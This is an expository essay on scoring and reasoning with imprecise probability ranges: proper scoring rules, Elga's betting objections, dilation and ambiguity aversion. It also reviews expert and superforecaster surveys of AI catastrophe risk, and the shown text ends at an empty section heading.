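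Some scores do this for quantities. *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (Konek 2023) describes how the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in the United States graded ranges for numbers such as deaths. Its interval score adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing, which is $2/\alpha$ times the distance from the true number to the nearer end. (This α is a setting of the score, unrelated to ambiguity attitude.) The method works because the number of deaths eventually becomes known, whereas we never learn the probability of a flood, only whether one happened. If we apply the interval score to that outcome anyway, counting a flood as 100% and no flood as 0%, someone who believes the probability is 7% gets the best expected score by reporting 0% to 100% when α is 0.1, and exactly 0% when α is 0.2.

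In 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no continuous, real-valued scoring rule is strictly proper for probability intervals. "Real-valued" means that the penalty is a single number, and "continuous" means that a small change in the report changes the penalty only slightly.

An argument by Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, shows where the difficulty lies. Suppose a rule uses the Brier score for single numbers and gives the range 1% to 30% a penalty of 0.64 if the flood happens. A forecast of 20% has the same penalty in that case. There will always be some such number, because the penalties for single numbers run from 0 to 1 without a gap. If there is no flood, 20% costs 0.04, which leaves three possibilities for the range:

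- If the range costs less than 0.04, someone who believes exactly 20% does better by reporting 1% to 30%.
- If the range costs more than 0.04, someone with the range 1% to 30% does better by reporting 20%, whichever of their priors is right.
- If the range costs exactly 0.04, the two reports have the same penalty whatever happens, and the score gives nobody a reason to choose one over the other.

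Every option breaks strict propriety. A range has two ends that can vary independently, while the pairs of penalties that no other report beats lie along a curve. A continuous rule that places every range on that curve must give some different ranges the same pair.

Under the unanimity rule, the conflict arises even without continuity. A person with the range 1% to 30% would have to find reporting that range at least as good as reporting "7%" under every prior in the range, including 7%. But someone who believes exactly 7% must strictly prefer to report 7%. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proves that, under the unanimity rule, even a merely proper scoring rule must give every report the same score.

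### Ways round the theorem

Giving up only the continuity requirement is impractical. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's *Scoring imprecise credences* shows that the resulting scoring rule would have to be discontinuous almost everywhere, so tiny changes to a report could sharply change the penalty. Allowing infinite penalties doesn't help either.

The theorem does not rule out scores made of more than one number. Seidenfeld and his co-authors themselves proposed a lexicographic score, which ranks reports by one number and uses another only to break ties. Konek notes that this score is strictly proper for the lower and upper probabilities of a single event. But it is awkward in practice, because averaging scores over many questions, or training a computer model to reduce them, requires a single number that varies smoothly.

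Another approach keeps the Brier score but asks for every forecast the person would find acceptable under it. If they accept any forecast that is best under at least one of their priors, they will list exactly the probabilities in their set. This works even if the set has gaps, as when a coin comes from a factory whose coins land heads either a quarter or three quarters of the time. Schervish and colleagues prove that the list is the same under every strictly proper rule. The weakness is that if the observer then scores one number from the list, a person with a range has no clear reason to prefer giving the full list to giving a shorter one.

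Singh and colleagues score ranges using a random weight. In a simple case of their method, the forecaster reports the two ends of a range, and a computer draws the weight, mixes the ends with it and applies the Brier score to the result. With a weight of one half, a report of 1% to 30% becomes 15.5%. The forecaster is meant to work out their expected score by mixing the ends of their true range with the same weight. For any given weight, the best report is one that produces the same mixture as the true range, and only the honest range does so for every weight. If the true range is 1% to 30%, a flat report of 15.5% would match it only at a weight of one half, and would raise the expected penalty by about 0.007 on average.

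The method depends on the forecaster accepting the computer's weight as the right way to resolve their own uncertainty. Someone who always privately uses the midpoint does best by reporting 15.5% alone, so the observer doesn't learn the range. Announcing a fixed weight in advance doesn't work either, because all ranges with the same mixture then score the same. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) describes the closest work on rewarding truthful sets of probabilities as mainly theoretical, with no complete procedure for applying it.

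The theorem doesn't apply to methods based on choices because they don't score a report against the outcome alone. Abdellaoui and colleagues cite the theorem as one reason to use their ambiguous urns, where a person's payment may also depend on a draw from the urn.

### Can a range be more accurate?

Philosophers have a parallel debate that doesn't involve payments. They treat a score as a measure of how far a belief is from the truth, and ask whether aiming for accuracy could ever require a range. James Joyce holds both that rules of evidence exist to make beliefs accurate and that vague evidence calls for a set of probabilities. In Schoenfield's main example, you know only that a coin's chance of landing heads is between 5% and 95%. Joyce thinks someone who settles on 50% acts as if they had some reason to rule out the other chances.

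Schoenfield challenges this combination with an argument about matching penalties. If a single number measures accuracy, then for any range some precise probability is at least as accurate whether the coin lands heads or tails, so accuracy can't require the range. Joyce answers that an indeterminate belief has an indeterminate accuracy. Under the Brier score, for example, the range from 1/3 to 2/3 would have every penalty from 1/9 to 4/9. Schoenfield argues that even if the measure of accuracy isn't a number, accuracy still can't require the range.

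Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler think Joyce's answer would apply to precise beliefs too, since someone with accurate precise beliefs about Seattle's weather and inaccurate ones about German geography has no obvious overall accuracy either. They would instead drop the principle that a rational person must regard their own belief as the only rational one, and require only that the person regard it as one of the rational ones. Measures of accuracy for ranges then exist, but under some mild further conditions, every such measure gives a range the same score as some single number inside it. If that number is the midpoint, "0% to 100%" gets the same score as "50%".

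They do not conclude that ranges are a mistake. Someone who has tossed a coin dozens of times and found it fair has better evidence than someone who has never seen it tossed, and a range can show that difference even if it doesn't improve accuracy. I think the most useful result of the debate for anyone reporting a forecast is that a range describes the evidence, which accuracy scores don't measure.

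Others still look for a link between ranges and accuracy. According to *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence*, only some combinations of accuracy measure and decision rule recommend ranges. In *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield object that the standard approaches let a person switch freely between a number and a range without new evidence. They argue that it can be rational to move arbitrarily from a range to a number, but never from a number to a range.

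Konek's scores add up penalties for two kinds of error: accepting trades that lose money and declining trades that would have made money. Suppose someone with the range 1% to 30% can buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if the flood happens, at every price from nothing to $1. They buy below 1 cent, sell above 30 cents and decline everything in between. Once the outcome is known, they will have made some errors of each kind.

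In this simple version, if a lost dollar counts twice as much as a missed one, someone who believes exactly 7% does best by reporting 3.6% to 13.1%. A range of 1% to 30% is the best report for someone with a single probability only if that probability is about 6.2% and a lost dollar counts about 6.5 times as much as a missed one. The width of such a range comes from the weights in the score, so an observer can't infer anything from it about the forecaster's evidence.

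Konek accepts that such scores encourage tactical reports, but doubts that this is always bad. Public health officials might want experts to report more cautiously than their beliefs warrant, and an overcautious expert might be more useful if the score pushed them towards a narrower range. This is reasonable if the forecast is meant to guide action, but less helpful to someone who wants to know what the expert believes.

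### What the extra digits are worth

Scores for single numbers can at least show whether precision carries information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Jeffrey Friedman, Joshua Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts from a large geopolitical tournament into coarser categories, including those matching the verbal expressions recommended to intelligence analysts, and scored them again. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. The result did not depend on extreme probabilities, short time horizons or a particular scoring rule.

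So forecasters who said 7% rather than "unlikely" were, on average, conveying real information. But the gain on any one question can be tiny. If 7% is right, rounding it to 10% adds only 0.0009 to the expected Brier penalty, so the test requires many forecasts on questions whose outcomes become known. Nobody can repeat it for AI catastrophe, and skill at distinguishing 7% from 10% on elections and treaties may not carry over to an unprecedented event.

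Rounding a number is also different from reporting a range. The study counts against replacing an estimate of 7% with a vague word, but not against adding a range of 1% to 30% to describe the evidence behind that estimate.

Very small probabilities are even harder to check. If an event doesn't happen, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% differ by less than 0.0001 on the Brier score, although one is ten times the other. How a question is asked can change estimates by far more than a factor of ten. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed to a public survey in which asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that it was probably smaller among experts and experienced forecasters.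 Other readers wanted to see that tested.

### Questions that will not settle in time

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts). Some questions concerned 2050 or 2100, which was too far off for ordinary scoring to motivate participants.

For questions about years after 2030, the tournament used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those with the most accurate predictions scored highest. These predictions can be graded as soon as the forecasts are in. The hope is that people who expect others to reason carefully will look for the best answer themselves, because they expect the others to reach it.

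The incentive weakens when someone thinks the others are wrong. A participant who believes the probability is 20% but expects a typical answer of 1% scores best by predicting 1%, and reciprocal scoring doesn't directly reward them for reporting their own 20%. The method doesn't solve the problem of ranges either. A participant could give a range for the group's typical answer, and that range could be graded with an interval score, but it would express uncertainty about other people's opinions rather than about the catastrophe.

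Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that superforecasters had higher reciprocal scores than experts, and that in both groups people with higher scores gave lower estimates of risk. The median AI expert's forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, while the median among the top-scoring fifth, only five people, was 0.24%. If reciprocal scores track accuracy, the lower estimates deserve more weight. But the superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together. They were about as good as the experts at predicting the experts. Hadshar cites evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but notes that nobody knows whether this holds for long-range ones.

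In September 2025 the institute published accuracy results for short-run questions that had resolved. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so. In 2022 superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Accuracy on the short-run questions showed no clear relation to forecasters' estimates of the long-run risks.

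These results weaken the case for using superforecasters' record on other topics as a reason to trust them over experts on AI. They also bear indirectly on the long-run forecasts. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction risk by 2100 when told to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. Someone who learns that AI is progressing faster than they expected may therefore have reason to raise their own estimate.

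But the short-run results can't show which long-run forecasts are right. A passage quoted in the discussion of the institute's announcement says that the participants most and least worried about AI had largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. If two people make the same prediction for 2025, the outcome can't show whose forecast for 2100 is better. The institute plans to compare participants' accuracy on questions for 2024, 2030 and 2050, which would show whether people who forecast well over two years also forecast well over three decades.

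## Arguments for and against ranges when a decision rests on them

Philosophers and economists disagree about whether an expert with little evidence should have a precise probability at all. Precise forecasts are easier to reward with scoring rules than ranges are, but that doesn't settle the question. Much of their dispute is about what happens when someone has to act on a range.

### Evidence that does not single out a number

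Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues against ranges but begins with an example that makes them look attractive. A stranger pulls three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is the next thing to be toothpaste? No statistics cover the case, and the possible outcomes lack the symmetry of a coin's two sides. Any exact answer, such as 54%, seems to go beyond the evidence.

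The philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley hold that evidence like this warrants a range. They argue that even a perfect reasoner who had seen the same three objects would have no better grounds for 54% than for 50%.

One reply is to spread probability evenly over the possibilities, but the result then depends on how we describe them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives the example of ice in clouds, which scientists can describe by how long it stays up or by how fast it falls. Suppose we know only that it takes between one and four hours to fall out. If we spread probability evenly over the times, the chance that it takes less than two hours is 1/3. If we spread it evenly over the speeds, which run from a quarter of the cloud's depth per hour to the whole depth, the chance is 2/3. A range lets us avoid choosing between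 these descriptions.

This objection does not refute Elga's position, because his position does not require the evidence to support only one number. It allows two perfectly rational people to look at the same bag and have different probabilities, as long as each has a precise one.

Another argument for ranges is that a single probability does not show how much is known. Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, describes a doctor who gives two patients the same probability, two thirds, of having a disease that calls for invasive treatment. All the tests support this figure for one patient, but the evidence conflicts for the other. Expected utility theory requires the same recommendation for both, but it seems reasonable for the doctor to be more cautious with the second.

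Defenders of precision answer that the difference shows up in how a probability responds to new evidence. Someone who starts out thinking all biases of a coin are equally likely, and then sees 50 heads in 100 tosses, gives the next toss a 50% chance of heads. One more head raises this to only 50.5%. Without the 100 tosses, a single head would raise it from 50% to 67%. This difference between the two beliefs doesn't affect which bets the person accepts now, so it can't justify the doctor's caution. But it suggests that an expert could convey the weight of evidence by adding a sentence to a point estimate, without giving a range.

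The width of a range is an unreliable guide to the weight of evidence. Two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other can leave someone with a wide range despite plenty of evidence, and someone who is sure that a coin is fair can give a precise probability of heads without having seen it tossed.

Some ranges follow from precise probabilities. Suppose an engineer gives a pump a 30% chance of failing this year and its backup a 20% chance, but has no idea how the two failures are related. The chance that both fail is anywhere from 0% to 20%, and the chance that at least one fails is anywhere from 30% to 50%. The engineer could give a single number for either only by assuming a relationship without evidence.

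### Elga's two bets

Elga objects that nobody can say how a range should guide action. Suppose bet A loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it doesn't, while bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. You know you will be offered A and then immediately B, and will learn nothing about the weather in between. Taking both guarantees $5, so someone who cares only about money would be foolish to refuse both.

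Anyone with a precise probability accepts at least one of the bets, because A is attractive if rain is less than 60% likely and B is attractive if it is more than 40% likely. But if your range for rain is 10% to 80%, the expected gain ranges from −$5 to $12.50 for A and from −$7.50 to $10 for B. Under the unanimity rule, you can't rank either bet against refusing it, so you may refuse A and then B.

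The same problem arises for narrower ranges when the stakes are different. For the forecaster who gives a flood a 1% to 30% chance, suppose A loses $80 if there is a flood and wins $20 otherwise, while B wins $85 if there is a flood and loses $15 otherwise.

| Bets accepted | Lowest expected gain | Highest expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $0 |
| A only | −$10 | $19 |
| B only | −$14 | $15 |
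| Both | $5 | $5 |

Elga considers several ways to avoid this problem. The forecaster could bet as if the probability were the midpoint of the range, 15.5%, and would then accept A. But if the evidence is too vague to justify a probability of exactly 15.5%, it seems odd for it to justify paying exactly $15.50 for a ticket that pays $100 if the river floods. The forecaster could instead narrow the range after refusing A, so that B becomes attractive. That would mean changing their estimate of the flood risk because they refused a bet, which is not evidence about the river.

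Another solution is to require people to choose consistently with their earlier choices, so that anyone who refuses A must accept B. Elga objects that B offers the same gains and losses to someone who refused A as to someone who was never offered A. If both care only about money, refusing B can't be irrational for just one of them.

Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend maxmin against Elga, and the table shows how it can avoid the trap. Once the forecaster holds A, adding B raises the worst case from −$10 to $5. A forecaster who looks ahead therefore accepts A, knowing that they will then accept B and gain a sure $5, whereas if they refuse A they will refuse B too. The same reasoning works for α-maxmin with α = 0.8. Elga's objection about earlier choices does not apply, because this forecaster would refuse B on its own whether or not they had been offered A. According to the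 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elga has acknowledged in an erratum that some rules for ranges forbid refusing both bets.

The unanimity rule still allows a person to refuse both bets. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, think Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong and that people with ranges can make reasonable sequences of choices. *Credal Dilemmas* (2014) goes further and treats such sequences as evidence for ranges, once we recognise how complicated our intuitions about rational choice are. A rule that lets someone pass up a sure $5 is still a poor guide for managing a series of related risks. A person in that position would do better to compare whole plans before choosing, since accepting both bets is better than refusing both on every prior.

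The dispute matters outside philosophy because the unanimity rule can recommend almost nothing when ranges are very wide. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *subjective probabilities should be sharp*, endorses Elga's conclusion. Its author therefore dismisses an argument that relies on ranges to conclude that altruists have no impartial reason to prefer any action to any other.

### Learning that widens a range, and ranges that never narrow

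Learning something can widen a range, an effect theorists call dilation. The philosopher Roger White illustrates it with a fair coin and a claim you know very little about. Suppose your range for the claim is 20% to 80%. A friend who knows whether the claim is true writes the correct answer, "true" or "false", on the heads side of the coin and the other word on the tails side, then paints over the original markings. The friend tosses the coin, and it lands with "true" facing up.

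Before the toss, you gave heads a probability of one half. Now the coin shows heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, so heads is as likely as the claim is to be true, and your range for heads is 20% to 80%. If "false" had landed face up, heads would have been as likely as the claim is to be false, which also gives 20% to 80%, so your range was going to widen whatever you saw. White argues that if you know this in advance, you should already have the wide range.

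Dilation can also make people avoid information. Suppose you follow maxmin and can choose between $40 and a bet that pays $100 on heads. Without looking at the coin, you would take the bet, which is worth $50 to you. After looking, you would take the $40, because the bet is worth only $20 in the worst case. If you foresee this, you will pay up to $10 to choose without looking.

Wheeler (2021), in *Comment*, traces dilation to the mistaken assumption that the word on the coin is independent of whether it landed heads. The two are independent only if the claim has a probability of exactly one half. Seeing "true" is evidence for heads if your prior makes the claim likely, and for tails if your prior makes it unlikely. People with different precise probabilities for the claim would therefore agree about heads before the toss and disagree afterwards, without anyone having reasoned badly. Wheeler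 adds that some decision rules for ranges never recommend paying to avoid information. This is a good defence of the wider range, though Wheeler admits that no single rule is best in every respect.

The opposite difficulty, belief inertia, is that some ranges never narrow. Suppose someone thinks a hypothesis could have any probability from 0% to 100%, and then sees evidence that is ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true. Each probability in the range rises, except 0% and 100%, but together they still cover the whole range, and more evidence of this kind won't narrow it.

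A range that stops short of these extremes does move with evidence. The same evidence would turn a range of 1% to 30% into one of 9% to 81%, and evidence ten times as likely if the hypothesis is false would turn the original range into one of 0.1% to 4%. Walley accepts that people who start with no opinion at all will learn nothing, and recommends starting with a slightly narrower set. *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley, 2022) argues that inertia does not affect a large class of ranges. Neither answer fully suits those who want the range to include every probability compatible with the evidence, because they then need another reason to exclude the extremes.

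Hill (2019), in *Updating Confidence in Beliefs*, suggests that people may have reason to discard priors that gave a very low probability to what they observed. Suppose the evidence had a 50% chance of appearing if the hypothesis is true and a 5% chance if it is false. Someone who starts with priors from 0% to 100%, and drops every prior that gave the evidence less than a 20% chance, keeps only priors of at least one third for the hypothesis. After they update on the evidence, their range is 83% to 100%. The method narrows the range, but the result depends on the cutoff, which someone has to choose.

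### Al-Najjar and Weinstein's critique

In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein deny that Ellsberg's choices are rational and ask whether people would stand by those choices after seeing the consequences. An earlier version, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), works through consequences that they think would embarrass anyone. We can adapt their examples to the urn of 90 balls and the cautious person who knows that 30 are red and thinks that 10 to 50 are blue.

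Suppose green pays $100. If the ball is not green, the person is told so and then chooses whether red or blue will pay $100. In advance, they plan to choose blue because they prefer a bet on blue-or-green to one on red-or-green. But after they learn that the ball isn't green and update each prior, they prefer red, because its chance is at least 30 in 80, while the chance of blue could be as low as 10 in 40.

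People who don't foresee this can lose money for certain. They would turn down a bet on red-or-green with a $1 bonus because they expect to do better by choosing blue later, but would end up with the same bet without the bonus. Those who foresee it would pay up to $22 to choose before learning whether the ball is green.

They could also stick to the original plan, but then sunk costs affect what they do. Suppose the $100 on green is an optional extra. If it costs $30, the person buys it and, on learning that the ball isn't green, chooses blue. If it costs $40, they don't buy it and, on learning the same thing, choose red, even though the remaining choice is identical in both cases. The person could make their beliefs fit the plan by discarding every prior with fewer than 18 blue balls, but they would have to do this only if they had bought the extra, so their beliefs would depend on something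 other than the evidence.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people make Ellsberg's choices because they misapply a habit that is sensible in everyday life. It is wise to avoid betting on colours whose numbers are kept secret when the stranger offering the bet may have filled the urn, but an experimenter's urn presents no such danger.

These examples count against combining a range with a fixed dislike of ambiguity, but they don't show that the person should have had a precise probability for blue. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explicitly set aside theories in which people can't rank some options. Under the unanimity rule, the person can't rank red against blue either before or after learning that the ball isn't green, so no preference reverses. *Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling* (2009) replies that many of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's key arguments don't apply to more recent models of ambiguity,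 and that Ellsberg's examples are not the best source of reasons to take ambiguity into account.

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees that nobody has justified ambiguity aversion as a taste, but still uses a range of priors. Nehring treats ambiguity as doubt about which prior is right, and argues that the rational response is to look for a robust choice that gives due weight to all the reasonable priors.

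Defenders of ranges still have to explain why people shouldn't simply pick a reasonable number and act on it. Nehring answers with a version of Pascal's wager in which more than 20 possible gods each demand exclusive worship. A secular life is worth −10 if any god exists and 0 if none does. Following a particular faith is worth 9 if its god exists, −11 if another does and −1 if none does. A faith is therefore better than a secular life only if its god has a probability above 5%. The evidence is the same for every god, but they can't all have a probability above 5%. So anyone who picks a faith is acting on a probability they have no more reason to give its god than any other. Nehring concludes that people should live a secular life.

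The drawback is that a person's choice between two options can depend on what else is available, which most economists regard as irrational. For example, the argument from symmetry no longer applies when only one faith is available. Nehring defends this dependence by distinguishing how good an option is from how well a person can justify choosing it from a particular list. The argument is convincing when the options are symmetrical, but it is less useful for choosing between buying a safeguard and going without one.

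In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein acknowledge that the standard theory does not specify what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. An expert with little evidence could therefore accept their whole critique and still not know which number to report.

### A safeguard that a point estimate rejects

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100, and a safeguard that costs 10 would prevent the loss. A forecaster puts the probability of the catastrophe at 1% to 30% and follows α-maxmin with α = 0.8. An observer who measured the forecaster's belief by offering bets on the event would obtain a matching probability of 6.8%, as in the flood example. The expected loss would then be 6.8, which is less than the cost of the safeguard, so the observer would advise against it.

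The forecaster would buy it. Without the safeguard, the forecaster's expected utility is −30 on the worst prior and −1 on the best, and so the value of going without is

$$0.8 \times (-30) + 0.2 \times (-1) = -24.2.$$

The forecaster would pay up to 24.2 for protection, more than three times the amount based on the point estimate. A cautious forecaster gives most weight to the end of the range that is worse for them, which is the low end if they have bet on the catastrophe happening and the high end if they are exposed to the loss.

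The observer could have found the right figure by offering bets against the event. The forecaster's matching probability for no catastrophe is 75.8%, which leaves 24.2% for catastrophe. The Brier score would also have produced 24.2%, because this forecaster prefers the penalty for that report to the penalty for any other. A person with a range can therefore give quite different numbers depending on how someone asks, and a number obtained from bets on an event can badly mislead someone who wants to insure against it.

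### Who supplies the caution

Often one person estimates the risk and another decides what to do about it. Hill points out that the standard theory suits this arrangement, because the expert can supply the probability and the policy maker the values. That works if the expert has a single probability. But if the expert has a range, a single number such as 6.8% or 24.2% already reflects the expert's attitude to ambiguity, so a policy maker who adds a safety margin may count the same caution twice.

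A range lets the policy maker apply their own attitude to ambiguity. Suppose the forecaster's colleague has a range of 6.8% to 24.2% and looks only at the worst case. The colleague then values the exposure at −24.2, as the forecaster does, so the two experts would make the same decision for themselves. But a more relaxed policy maker, with an α of 0.3, would value going without the safeguard at −9.7 using the forecaster's range and −12.0 using the colleague's, and would buy the safeguard only in the second case. The policy maker could not have seen this difference from either 6.8% or 24.2% alone.

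The advantage disappears if experts stretch their ranges. An expert who reports "0% to 60%" is harder to prove wrong than one who reports "1% to 30%", so anyone worried about blame has a reason to choose the wider range. With α at 0.8, this would raise the value of protection from 24.2 to 48, so an expert trying to avoid criticism could lead someone else to spend twice as much. The philosopher Jon Williamson similarly objects that people may refuse every bet except at extremely favourable odds, in which case the gap between their buying and selling prices is little evidence of what they believe. Mark Kaplan answers that forcing people to name a single price can misrepresent them too, since someone who says 0.8 under pressure may have no reason for choosing that number.

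The ends of a range can also be falsely precise. If the evidence doesn't justify exactly 7%, it probably doesn't justify exactly 1% and exactly 30% either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's practical answer is to make a description of belief only as complicated as its use requires. That is reasonable when small changes to the ends don't affect the decision, so users should check whether they do.

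Even an honestly reported range doesn't determine what to do. The table applies several decision rules to the safeguard that costs 10, using the range of 1% to 30%.

| Rule | Value of going without | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | −30 | Buy |
| α-maxmin, α = 0.8 | −24.2 | Buy |
| Midpoint of the range | −15.5 | Buy |
| α-maxmin, α = 0.3 | −9.7 | Go without |
| Unanimity | −30 to −1 | No ranking |
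| Nehring's rule | −30 to −1 | Toss a fair coin |

Nehring's rule chooses at random between any two options that the priors leave unranked, though Nehring expects the rule to prove too simple. Someone who finds a random choice absurd here can avoid it only by narrowing the range until it no longer extends to both sides of 10%. If the probability of catastrophe is at least 10% on every prior, buying is at least as good as going without on all of them. If it is at most 10% on every prior, going without is at least as good as buying.

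### Matching confidence to the stakes

Hill proposes that people should need more confidence in a belief before relying on it when more is at stake in the decision. In one of Hill's examples, someone knows only that at least 10 of the 100 balls in an urn are black and at least 20 are white. They might pay no more than $100,000 for a bet that pays $1 million on black. If the prize were $1, they might pay far more than 10 cents. Maxmin with a fixed set of priors requires the same caution in both cases.

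To allow for this, Hill replaces the single set of priors with a series of sets, each inside the next. The larger the set, the fewer and vaguer the statements it supports, and the more confidence the person has in them. Hill compares the sets to widening circles of scientists, from a few leading figures to the whole profession, where a statement that everyone accepts deserves more confidence than one that only the leading figures accept.

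A function $D$, the cautiousness coefficient, assigns a set to each decision, with larger sets for higher stakes. Combined with maxmin, this gives an act $f$ the value

$$V(f) = \min_{p \in D(f)} \sum_s u(f(s))\,p(s).$$

It can be combined with the unanimity rule in the same way.

Suppose an expert says "5% to 9%" with low confidence and "1% to 30%" with high confidence. A policy maker deciding whether to buy a $10 safeguard against a $100 loss might use the first range. The highest expected loss is $9, so they would not buy it. If the safeguard cost $10 million and the loss were $100 million, they might use the second range. The highest expected loss would be $30 million, so they would buy the safeguard, although the ratio of cost to loss is the same.

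Hill's proposal keeps the two jobs separate, because the expert supplies the series of ranges and the policy maker sets the cautiousness coefficient. It also makes Elga's original bets less troubling. With only $10 or $15 at stake, a person might use a set with only one probability, and would then accept at least one of the bets. With millions at stake, the problem returns for anyone who follows the unanimity rule.

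The proposal requires experts to mean the same thing by "high confidence", because otherwise a policy maker can't combine their reports with a single coefficient. *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting* proposes a scale for calibrating confidence between people. Hill (2025), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, considers climate policy, where scientists already attach levels of confidence to their estimates.

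Stakes can also be so high that the policy maker always uses the largest set, which is likely for a catastrophe that could end humanity's future. Hill's rule then works like ordinary maxmin with the widest range the expert reports, and the narrower ranges don't affect the decision. If the widest range reaches 100%, the policy maker will buy any fully effective safeguard that costs less than the loss from the catastrophe.

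## Expert estimates of AI catastrophe and the dispute over them

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, defined as the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The panel began in June 2025 and answers new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that it has 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

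The panelists gave separate probabilities for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

| AI-related catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
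|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 it is more than twelvefold.

The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe of the same size from any cause by 2100, which the median expert put at 15% with rapid progress. The institute then calculated AI's share of each person's total risk estimate. The median expert's share was about two thirds with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. In their written reasons, experts with high shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Others considered several routes serious dangers even apart from AI. Two experts who expect the same disasters may therefore give different figures for AI because they disagree about which disasters to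 attribute to it.

The figures also depend heavily on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

An expert's overall probability depends on how likely they think each scenario is. Suppose someone thinks the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is 2% if progress is slow, 5% if it is moderate and 10% if it is rapid. If they think the three scenarios are 30%, 50% and 20% likely, their overall probability is 5.1%. If they can't say how likely the scenarios are, their overall probability could be anywhere from 2% to 10%. The panel's medians can't be combined in this way, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on another.

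### The 2022 tournament and the argument that followed

The institute had used the same threshold in its 2022 tournament, without specifying how fast AI would progress. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster about 2%. For extinction, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The 12% is higher than the 2026 panel's figure for rapid progress, but this doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because only about 30 AI experts answered the tournament's question and the panel includes many economists and policy specialists.

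Participants in the tournament spent months trying to persuade each other, with money offered for succeeding, but few changed their minds. The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly and had them look for the source of the disagreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the concerned group, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. They defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. This strict definition explains only part of the gap, since the medians were still 32% and 1% when the question was whether more than 60% of humanity would die within five years.

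The two groups searched for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Even the answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. Neither group moved much towards the other during the project.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose both groups see evidence that is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. The sceptics should raise their estimate from 0.12% to 1.2%, and the concerned group should raise theirs from 20% to 71%. Both groups have reasoned correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 70. To bring the sceptics up to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming. Short of a disaster, few events before 2030 could provide evidence that strong.

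Much of the dispute came from the groups' differing views of how the world works in general, which forecasts about AI systems in the next few years don't test. Someone who thinks societies nearly always adapt to new technology in time will treat a frightening incident as the warning that prompts them to adapt, while someone who doubts this will treat it as the first of many. In the 2026 survey, some experts likewise expected warning events to lead to protective rules before any catastrophe reached the 10% threshold.

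Most panelists changed their forecasts only a little after nine months of progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares two rounds of forecasts of AI's impact on society by 2040, on a scale where 10, the top level, means changes as large as the rise of humans. Of 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast. The average forecast rose by 0.2 levels for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters.

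### What researchers say in surveys

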